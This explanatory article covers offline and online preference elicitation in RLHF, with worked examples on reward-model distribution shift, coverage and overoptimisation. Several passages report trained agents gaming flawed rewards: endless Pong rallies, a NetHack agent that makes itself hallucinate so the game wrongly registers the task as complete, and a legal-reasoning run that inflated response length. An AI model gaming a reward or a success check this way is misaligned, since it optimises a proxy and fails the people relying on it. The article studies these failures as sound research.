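# Offline and online preference elicitation for reward models: when fresh queries help during reinforcement learning and when they do not

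## What are offline and online preference elicitation?

Preference elicitation means asking a judge which of two or more outputs is best. The judge can be a person or an AI model, and the outputs can be summaries, chatbot replies or short clips of a simulated robot learning to walk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a *reward model* to the judge's answers so that it can give a numerical score to any output, including ones the judge never saw. They then train a *policy*, the game-playing agent or language model they want to improve, to produce outputs with high scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying current machine learning systems.

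A query is one question to the judge, and a label is the judge's answer. Elicitation is *offline* if the developers collect all the labels before reinforcement learning starts. It is *online* if the judge also labels outputs from the updated policy during training, and the developers refit the reward model on those labels.

### The training loop

A policy assigns a probability to each action an agent could take next, such as a move in a game or a language model's response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Games often provide the score, but nobody has a formula for a good summary. People can recognise a good backflip when they see one, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is unclear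 how to write a formula for even a simulated robot's backflip.

A person could in principle score every attempt, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much to score by hand. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips, and used a reward model to score everything else. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) similarly reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people in early experiments with text struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

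In this loop, the policy produces outputs, the judge compares some of them, supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning raises the policy's score under that model.

The judge can also be a language model. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) showed a language model two observations from a task and asked which one showed more progress towards a goal, with "no preference" as a permitted answer. One of their tasks was NetHack, a dungeon game with long episodes, procedurally generated levels and much that the player cannot see. The agent's only reward came from a reward model fitted to the judge's labels.

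### From comparisons to scores

A label records which output won and nothing about by how much. To get scores out of such labels, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

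The predicted probability that one clip is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. In their setting, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice, added up over all labelled pairs:

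$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the judge picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the judge picks B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. It widens the gap after a vote for A and narrows it after a vote for B, with a larger adjustment for B because the prediction was further off. Widening the gap from 1 to 2 would raise the predicted chance to 0.88 and cut the loss on a vote for A to about 0.13.

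Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, so the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the scores are equal. Klissarov and colleagues treat "no preference" the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted chance in the example from 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps it at 0.95, however large the gap between the scores. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to pick the best of four responses, which only adds terms to the denominator.

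Adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a single score means nothing on its own. Both teams therefore rescale the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before they train the policy. A more serious limitation is that the loss is computed only on pairs in the dataset, so the labels constrain the scores of outputs that resemble those pairs, and scores for other outputs are extrapolations.

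### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, one could simply push the policy towards the highest score it can reach. Ziegler and colleagues expected this to produce incoherent text on their sentiment task, and so they trained on a modified reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\rho$ the language model it started from. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to give some response, the penalty on that response is $0.1 \times \log 8$, about 0.21. This is called the "KL penalty" because the average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two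 distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, has a large effect on how much the policy favours higher-scoring responses. Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised reward, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the better-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. This is true whether the extra point reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

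Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic while the labellers judged style. In some runs, the researchers set a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% per update to keep the divergence near the target.

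Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, treat KL divergence as a budget so that they can compare algorithms at equal distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it adds no information about how the judge would rate the policy's new outputs. Getting that information requires asking the judge.

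### Three schedules for asking

Under offline elicitation, the judge's work ends before the policy's training begins:

1. Draw outputs from the starting policy, or take them from another source.
2. Have the judge label all the pairs.
3. Fit the reward model and freeze it.
4. Train the policy against it until the end of the run.

From step 4 on, the labels and the reward model stay fixed and only the policy changes.

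Batched elicitation, which many authors call iterated RLHF, repeats the procedure in rounds:

1. Draw outputs from the current policy and have the judge label them.
2. Refit the reward model with the new labels and freeze it again.
3. Train the policy against it for a while.
4. Go back to step 1.

Within a round, the reward model is just as frozen as in the offline case. It changes only between rounds.

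In continuous online elicitation, as Christiano and colleagues set it up, three processes run side by side:

- The policy acts, and reinforcement learning updates it to raise its predicted reward.
- The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to the judge.
- Supervised learning keeps fitting the reward model to all comparisons so far and passes the new version to the first process.

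In online elicitation, the reward model and the policy both keep training, so the reward that the policy optimizes changes over time. Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning algorithms partly for robustness to such changes.

Real projects fall between these types. Ziegler and colleagues ran one training run of two million episodes, each with one prompt and one response. They trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and going once through all the labels collected so far. Of the labels they planned to collect after the start, three quarters were due by the halfway point, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. If every label had been due at the start, elicitation would have been offline, which they note makes the training process much simpler.

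Commercial data collection tends to happen in batches for practical reasons. Lambert describes labelling companies that deliver preference data weekly, over perhaps six weeks, and mentions that Meta's language model Llama 2 involved 14 stages of data collection. A team that cannot use each delivery to improve its model before the next one arrives ends up paying for comparisons between outputs of models it has little confidence in.

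### Three things called "online"

Much of the confusion about this subject comes from the word "online", which different authors use for different things.

Some papers use "online" and "offline" to describe elicitation, meaning whether new labels can be collected during training. In *Q-Probe* (2024), a learner with online access to feedback can request the reward or preference for any output, or pair of outputs, on a training prompt, while a learner with offline access has only the labels already in the dataset. The offline setting in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) likewise allows no further queries to the source of preferences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, uses "online" for a reward model that trains in parallel with the agent, so that users can correct loopholes as the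 agent finds them.

Other researchers use "online" to mean that the responses are freshly sampled. In the online algorithm that Tang and colleagues study, the current policy generates new responses throughout training, and a preference model ranks them. But they trained that preference model on the same fixed set of comparisons that their offline algorithm uses, and no judge labelled the new responses. Tang and colleagues state this explicitly because it makes an advantage for the online algorithm less obvious than it would be in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each new sample earns a true reward.

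*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in reinforcement learning generally, "online" usually means that the learner keeps interacting with its environment, while an offline learner works from a fixed dataset. Klissarov and colleagues use "online" in this sense when they write of an "online policy" that improves. A learner can be online in this sense even when its reward model is fixed. For example, an agent could play millions of new games of NetHack while every reward it receives comes from a model that its developers finished before the first game.

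*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) combines two of these meanings by counting learning as online if the learner can query the source of preferences "or its approximator" during training. That definition is sensible for many purposes, but it obscures the difference between collecting new preferences and scoring new responses with an existing reward model. A frozen reward model is a function of existing labels, so using it to score more responses gives the developers no new information about the judge's preferences.

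Standard RLHF with a frozen reward model is therefore online in its sampling and offline in its elicitation. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, so that $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$ serves as the reward. On a fixed dataset, DPO is offline in both sampling and elicitation. Gao and colleagues stress that DPO can also run online if something can judge new responses as the policy produces them. The elicitation is then online too if a judge picks the winner, but offline if a frozen reward model does.

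| Method | Outputs that train the policy | New labels during training | Reward model during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | From the dataset | None | No separate one |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | From the current policy | None | Frozen |
| Online algorithm of Tang and colleagues | From the current policy | None | Frozen preference model |
| Batched elicitation | From the current policy | Between rounds | Frozen within each round |
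| Online variant of Ziegler and colleagues | From the current policy | Throughout | Retrained 19 times |
| Christiano and colleagues | From the current policy | Throughout | Changes continuously |
| Online DPO with a live judge | From the current policy | Throughout | No separate one |
| Reinforcement learning on a game's own score | From the current policy | None needed | None needed |

"On-policy" is a related term that describes which policy produced an output. Strictly, an on-policy sample comes from the current policy, so even comparisons between outputs of the starting policy stop being on-policy once training begins. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models. Labels collected during training need not be on-policy in either sense, since a judge could spend the whole run labelling old outputs, though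 Gao and colleagues find this rare. Below, online elicitation means collecting new labels on outputs of the current or a recent policy.

Offline preference labels describe a policy's behaviour before training changes it, and Klissarov and colleagues saw performance collapse in NetHack when they elicited preferences offline. Collecting new preferences on the policy's current outputs does not always help. Ziegler and colleagues found that it made no clear difference on two simple style tasks, and elsewhere refitting the reward model during training has done harm. Why do early preferences stop being enough, and why do fresh ones only sometimes help?

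## Why does a reward model fail when the policy moves away from its training data?

A frozen reward model's score for a given output stays the same throughout training, but the policy changes and produces different outputs. Researchers call the difference between the outputs a reward model learned from and the outputs it now scores *distribution shift*. Ziegler and colleagues expected a large shift whenever the trained policy ends up far from the starting one, and they collected labels during training to prevent it.

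### How rare errors become common

The judge compares only outputs that the early policy produces. If the policy produces a kind of output once in 1,000 attempts, even a few thousand comparisons will contain only a handful of examples. The reward model still scores that output, by extrapolating from whatever separated winners from losers in the other pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain that if longer answers always win in the labelled pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

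When a reward model extrapolates, it scores some outputs too high and others too low. Reinforcement learning makes the overrated outputs more frequent and the underrated ones rarer, so the average overestimate grows even though no individual score has changed. Underrating is also harmful because the policy misses out on good behaviour, but those errors don't become more common as training continues.

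Developers can easily overlook the problem because they usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. Held-out pairs from the old policy measure only how well it predicts preferences on the training distribution.

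### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three possible behaviours, and the reward model scores A and B correctly but badly overrates C.

| Behaviour | Starting probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

If the developers draw 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, about 2 of them contain C, and roughly one such dataset in seven contains no C. Even if C loses to A in both pairs, the labels barely affect the loss. Each adds 3.05, compared with 0.13 if the scores were correct, so together they add about 6 to a total of roughly 645. A lookup table with a separate entry for each behaviour would still learn from two labels, but a neural network shares its parameters across all outputs and may well leave C's score close to its extrapolated value.

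At this stage the error looks harmless. The score for C is 5 points too high, but C comes up once in 1,000 attempts, so the mean error is 0.005.

Now train the policy with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. As the previous section explained, the optimum is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward. With $\beta = 1$ the weights are:

- A: $0.70 \times e^0 = 0.70$
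- B: $0.299 \times e^1 \approx 0.813$
- C: $0.001 \times e^3 \approx 0.020$

These add up to 1.533, so C has a probability of 1.3% and B has 53%. True reward rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so the training has worked despite the error.

With $\beta = 0.25$, the exponents are four times as large. B's weight becomes $0.299 \times e^4 \approx 16.3$ and C's becomes $0.001 \times e^{12} \approx 162.8$. The weights now total 179.8, so C has a probability of about 91%, and true reward falls to about −1.7.

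| Policy | A | B | C | Learned reward | True reward | Mean error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0.7$ | 34.6% | 61.8% | 3.6% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −1.72 | 4.53 | 6.04 |

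The learned reward keeps rising down the table, while true reward peaks near $\beta = 0.7$. True reward falls below that point because weak regularisation combines with the 5-point error on C. With correct scores, the policy at $\beta = 0.25$ would have reached a true reward of 0.96. The error multiplies C's odds against A or B by $e^{5/\beta}$, a relation that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies to any shift in a reward difference. That factor is about 148 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.25$.

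One batch of labels on the new policy's outputs would reveal the error. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the $\beta = 0.25$ policy, about 991 contain C. Most of those compare C with itself, but about 164 compare it with B and about 7 with A. The reward model predicts that C will win about 145 of the 164 comparisons with B, but the judge, following the true rewards, would prefer C in about 8.

The developers could also ask for preferences earlier. At $\beta = 1$, the policy yields about 26 pairs in 1,000 that compare C with A or B, 13 times as many as the starting policy, and C is still too rare to do much harm.

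### Coverage

A simple bound describes how much worse the error can get. Let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on output $y$, $\rho$ the old policy and $\pi$ the new one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\,\rho(y)\,e(y) \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} \times \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[e].$$

The expected error under the new policy is at most the expected error under the old policy times the largest ratio of new to old probability for any output. In the example, C's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.905, a ratio of 905, so the bound is $905 \times 0.005$, or about 4.5. The actual error equals the bound because only C has any error, and C's probability grew by the largest factor. If every output had an error of 0.005, the expected error would be 0.005 under any policy.

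The bound describes a worst case, but reward maximisation tends to produce it. The ratio at the penalised optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so it is largest on the output with the highest learned reward, which may well be a badly overrated one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats reward modelling as a prediction problem with exponential weights. The ordinary average error on the old data is a poor guide to how the optimised policy will perform.

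Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define *coverage* using the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. A dataset covers a policy if this ratio stays below some constant $C$, and coverage is good if $C$ is small. Good coverage means that responses the new policy gives often also appear reasonably often in the old data. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires the ratio to stay below $C$ for every possible policy. This is guaranteed if the starting model gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$. That is possible only if there are at most $C$ responses, so $C$ must be enormous for all but very short texts.

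A KL penalty gives limited protection because KL divergence is an average, while the error bound depends on the maximum probability ratio between the new and old policies. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the ratio is 10,000, but the response adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. Song and colleagues point out that the error can grow exponentially when the policy changes, even with a limit on KL.

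The KL penalty still helps. RLHF with a frozen reward model can provably find a near-optimal policy if the probability ratio is reasonably small for every policy within the KL limit, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage. The RLHF policy generates fresh responses, so the penalty can act on responses missing from the dataset, while DPO may move probability onto such responses unchecked. Neither method receives new labels in this comparison.

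New labels improve coverage itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner restricted to pairs from the starting policy with one that labels a fresh batch from its current policy in every round. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, the offline learner needs a number of labels proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is here a related measure of how poorly the starting policy covers the target. The on-policy learner needs about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore requires 100 times as many labels for the offline learner, but only a fixed number of additional labels for the on-policy learner. Each sufficiently large batch produces a policy closer to the target, whose outputs make the next batch more informative. The proof assumes a judge who follows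 the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a simple mathematical family of policies, so it explains why fresh labels can help so much but does not predict the gain for a real language model.

Poor coverage also leaves good behaviour undiscovered, and sampling from the current policy may not fix this. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two actions in which the starting policy rarely takes the better one, and shows that online DPO with a live judge can stay well short of the optimum for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Offline DPO fails in the same way. Behaviour C was easy to expose because the policy had taken it up, but a good action that the policy never takes appears in no comparisons, so finding it requires deliberate exploration.

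### When a fixed heuristic goes stale

The example treats each output as a single choice. In a game, an action changes which states the agent reaches later, so a new policy also means the reward model must score new states. Klissarov and colleagues address this in an appendix, using a result from *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021).

The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Cheng and colleagues give the agent a heuristic $h$, a guess at each state's best achievable value. They add $(1-\lambda)\gamma$ times the expected $h$ of the next state to the reward and lower the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$. With $\lambda = 1$, the task is unchanged. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the agent plan less far ahead and rely on the heuristic for the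 rest, which speeds up learning if the heuristic is good.

Klissarov and colleagues let the reward model play the part of $h$ and write the policy's shortfall in the original task as

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[V^* - V^{\pi}] = c_1\,\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\tilde V^* - \tilde V^{\pi}] + c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{D^{\pi}}[\tilde V^* - \tilde V^{\pi}] + c_3\,\mathbb{E}_{D^{\pi}}[h - \tilde V^*].$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $V^\pi$ is the current policy's value. A tilde marks the same quantity in the modified task. $D_0$ is the initial data, and $D^\pi$ is the data the current policy generates. The constants are nonnegative. The terms with $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how far the policy is from optimal in the modified task. The last term measures how much the heuristic overrates the states the current policy leads to.

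That last average is taken over $D^\pi$, which changes whenever the policy does. A heuristic can be accurate throughout $D_0$ and still be far too high in the states the agent reaches a million steps later. Klissarov and colleagues call such a heuristic "stale" and conclude that it must be updated on data from the current policy. The constant $c_3$ can also be large. In the original theorem it is $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 49.5 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so an average overestimate of 0.1 adds about 5 to the shortfall.

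The theorem of Cheng and colleagues is an exact identity that holds for any policy and any heuristic. It proves that overestimates count in proportion to how often the current policy encounters them, and that accuracy on old data doesn't by itself keep the last term small. It doesn't prove that the heuristic must be updated, because a heuristic $h$ equal to $V^*$ introduces no bias whatever the policy visits. More practically, a heuristic that never exceeds $\tilde V^*$ can't make the last term positive. Cheng and colleagues show how to build such pessimistic heuristics from a fixed dataset that covers the states an optimal policy would visit, so pessimism is, at least in theory, an alternative to fresh labels.

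The version in the appendix also omits the original theorem's $V^* - \tilde V^*$ term on the starting states, and without it the equation can fail. For example, in a task with positive rewards, if $h$ is zero everywhere and the policy is optimal in the modified task, the $c_1$ and $c_2$ terms vanish and the last term is negative. But the left side can't be negative, because no policy can do better than $V^*$. The missing term doesn't depend on the current policy's data, so the point about staleness still holds, but one can't minimise the shortfall by shrinking only the other three terms.

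The theorem also differs from the experiment in that it adds the heuristic to the task's true reward, whereas the NetHack agent received only the learned reward. The decomposition plausibly explains why the offline NetHack run collapsed, but it doesn't establish the cause. Klissarov and colleagues say only that frequent policy updates were the likely cause.

### The overoptimisation curve

In the A/B/C example, true reward rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in 2022, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the judge because human labels would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

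They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. (They write $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the KL penalty here.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ allows the policy to move further before the gold score declines. For *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the curve was $d(a - bd)$. They chose that formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

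Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to reward models failing outside their training distribution. This is their interpretation of the curve, and they didn't test it separately. Random noise in the learned reward isn't enough to explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher learned reward would raise the true reward by less than the learned reward, but the true reward would keep rising.

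Several of their other results matter for elicitation. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same labels didn't improve the gold score, while one pass over four times as many labels improved it substantially. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that the KL result may depend on their training settings.

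Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the curve with open models and made the test more realistic by flipping 25% of the labels. They also trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and either penalised responses whose scores varied across the five or used the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, both methods prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. This fits the extrapolation explanation, because the scores of models trained on the same labels can vary more where those labels provide little information. It also shows that developers can reduce overoptimisation without asking the judge for more labels.

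The problem also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

A more recent result concerns how many labels a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the improvement in true reward is at most

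$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind the data limit is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution improves only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. Making use of twice the KL budget takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons, for instance a million where a thousand was enough.

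They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best achievable gold score very closely, although plain $\log M$ did about as well for the smallest reward models. If $p = 1$, the bound grows by a factor of only about 1.4 over that 500-fold range, which suggests that collecting more of the same labels would do little to fix offline elicitation. But the theorem assumes that the developers choose every pair without any knowledge of the rewards, so the bound does not apply to labels chosen in response to what the policy has learned. The experiments also trained no policy and only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model.

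*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports this failure in a training run on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, with no initial improvement. Responses grew by 87 words on average, many reached the length limit, and citations and legal jargon became more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used their formula to estimate what batched elicitation could achieve. Suppose that developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

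$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

Fresh labels add $b\,d \log k$, so the gain is larger when the policy travels further (larger $d$) and when the reward model is less robust (larger $b$). Each doubling of the number of rounds, $k$, adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. They didn't run this experiment, and they expected the formula to break down for very short rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same general pattern in later work, where retraining reward models on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each successive round.

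## What happens in games and robot control when preferences are elicited only at the start?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues took their online method, which had learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games, and changed it so that the judge compared clips only at the beginning of training. The offline version performed poorly, and some of its agents learned strange behaviors. In later experiments on NetHack, one reward model trained entirely offline did very well, but another attempt at offline elicitation collapsed.

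### Robots and Atari games

The offline version was one of six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to measure its effect. A program judged the clips by always choosing the one with the higher true reward, or marking a tie when the rewards were equal, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results.

Christiano and colleagues gave every version of the method 700 labels on the robotics tasks, which ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and averaged five runs. On the Atari games, they used 5,500 labels per run, or 5,000 for the offline version, and averaged three runs. The online method also begins with clips from an untrained policy, but these account for only 175 of the 700 robotics labels and 500 of the 5,500 Atari labels. It collects the rest as the policy improves, at a gradually falling rate.

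With online elicitation, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues show the offline results as learning curves and don't quantify the gap, but they single out offline training for its poor performance. In Pong, offline training sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any. Their extremely long rallies repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

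Christiano and colleagues attribute this to changes in the situations the agent visits as it learns. A reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to behaviour that does badly on the true reward as a whole.

This could happen in Pong, where the true reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. A beginner loses nearly every point, so early clips contain hardly any won points. Suppose the reward model learns to score a lost point as −1 and everything else, including a won point, as 0. An agent would then receive −5 for winning a game 21–5 and 0 for rallying forever, so the learned reward favours the endless rally. The agent had no other reason to finish the game, because Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes to avoid revealing information about the task.

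A shortage of labels doesn't explain why the offline agents failed at Pong. They had 5,000 labels, and 3,300 were enough for agents trained with online elicitation to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The Atari runs with human judges provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Agents trained on human labels often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors' uneven working rates may have concentrated the labels in a narrow range of situations, although human error and disagreement between contractors could also explain the gap.

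They conclude that human feedback in general needs to be intertwined with reinforcement learning. The ablation doesn't quite support a claim that broad, because it changed both when the judge gave the labels and how skilled the agent in the clips was. Offline labels on clips from agents at every skill level might have done much better.

Researchers still use online elicitation in robot control. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a new method with four baselines on six simulated tasks, such as walking and running. Because every method received feedback during training, the comparison can't show how much any of them gains over an offline version. The results do suggest that the timing of online queries matters, since three of the baselines normally spread their queries evenly over training and the baselines did worse on the new method's schedule.

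### A frozen reward that worked

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used offline labels on a wide range of behaviour in NetHack. They trained a reward model on a language model's preferences, froze it and then trained an agent against it. For simplicity, they chose not to update the reward model on the new agent's experience.

The observations came from an earlier agent trained for a billion steps to maximise the game's own score. The researchers saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps and repeated the process with ten random seeds, which gave them about 10,000 episodes from every stage of training. They drew 500,000 pairs of observations from these episodes. Both the judge (a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2) and the reward model saw only the short text messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens."

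Before giving the learned reward to the agent, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues made two adjustments. They set the reward for messages in the lower half of the score distribution to zero, and they divided the rest by a power of the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode:

$$r_{\text{used}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3} \quad \text{if } r(m) \text{ is above the threshold, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

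Here $m$ is the message and $N(m)$ is the count. The reward for a message falls to an eighth of its original value on the second appearance and to a twenty-seventh on the third.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the game score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. Agents trained with Motif also made progress on tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, while agents trained only on the task's own reward never succeeded at these tasks.

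On the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, the agent trained on the combined reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate. If another monster then looked like the Oracle, the game registered the task as complete. Neither reward alone produced this behavior. The agent was exploiting a flaw in how the task detected success, so the result isn't evidence that the offline preferences had become outdated.

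Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues also tested how much the range of the data mattered. Motif lost little performance when they removed every pair with an observation from the best or worst quarter of episodes, or from any episode that scored above 700. Each of these cuts left about 100,000 pairs. Performance broke down completely only after more extreme cuts, which left a few tens of thousands. These cuts made the dataset smaller as well as narrower, so the test doesn't separate the effect of size from that of range. The agents also received the game score as a reward, which could have compensated for errors in the learned reward.

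Still, Motif is strong evidence that a frozen reward can keep working as the policy improves. Its agents did much better than the agent that generated the data, sometimes doubling its performance.

### The NetHack collapse

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues tried to do without the count. Counting is easy for short text messages but difficult in many practical settings. Camera images, for example, rarely repeat exactly.

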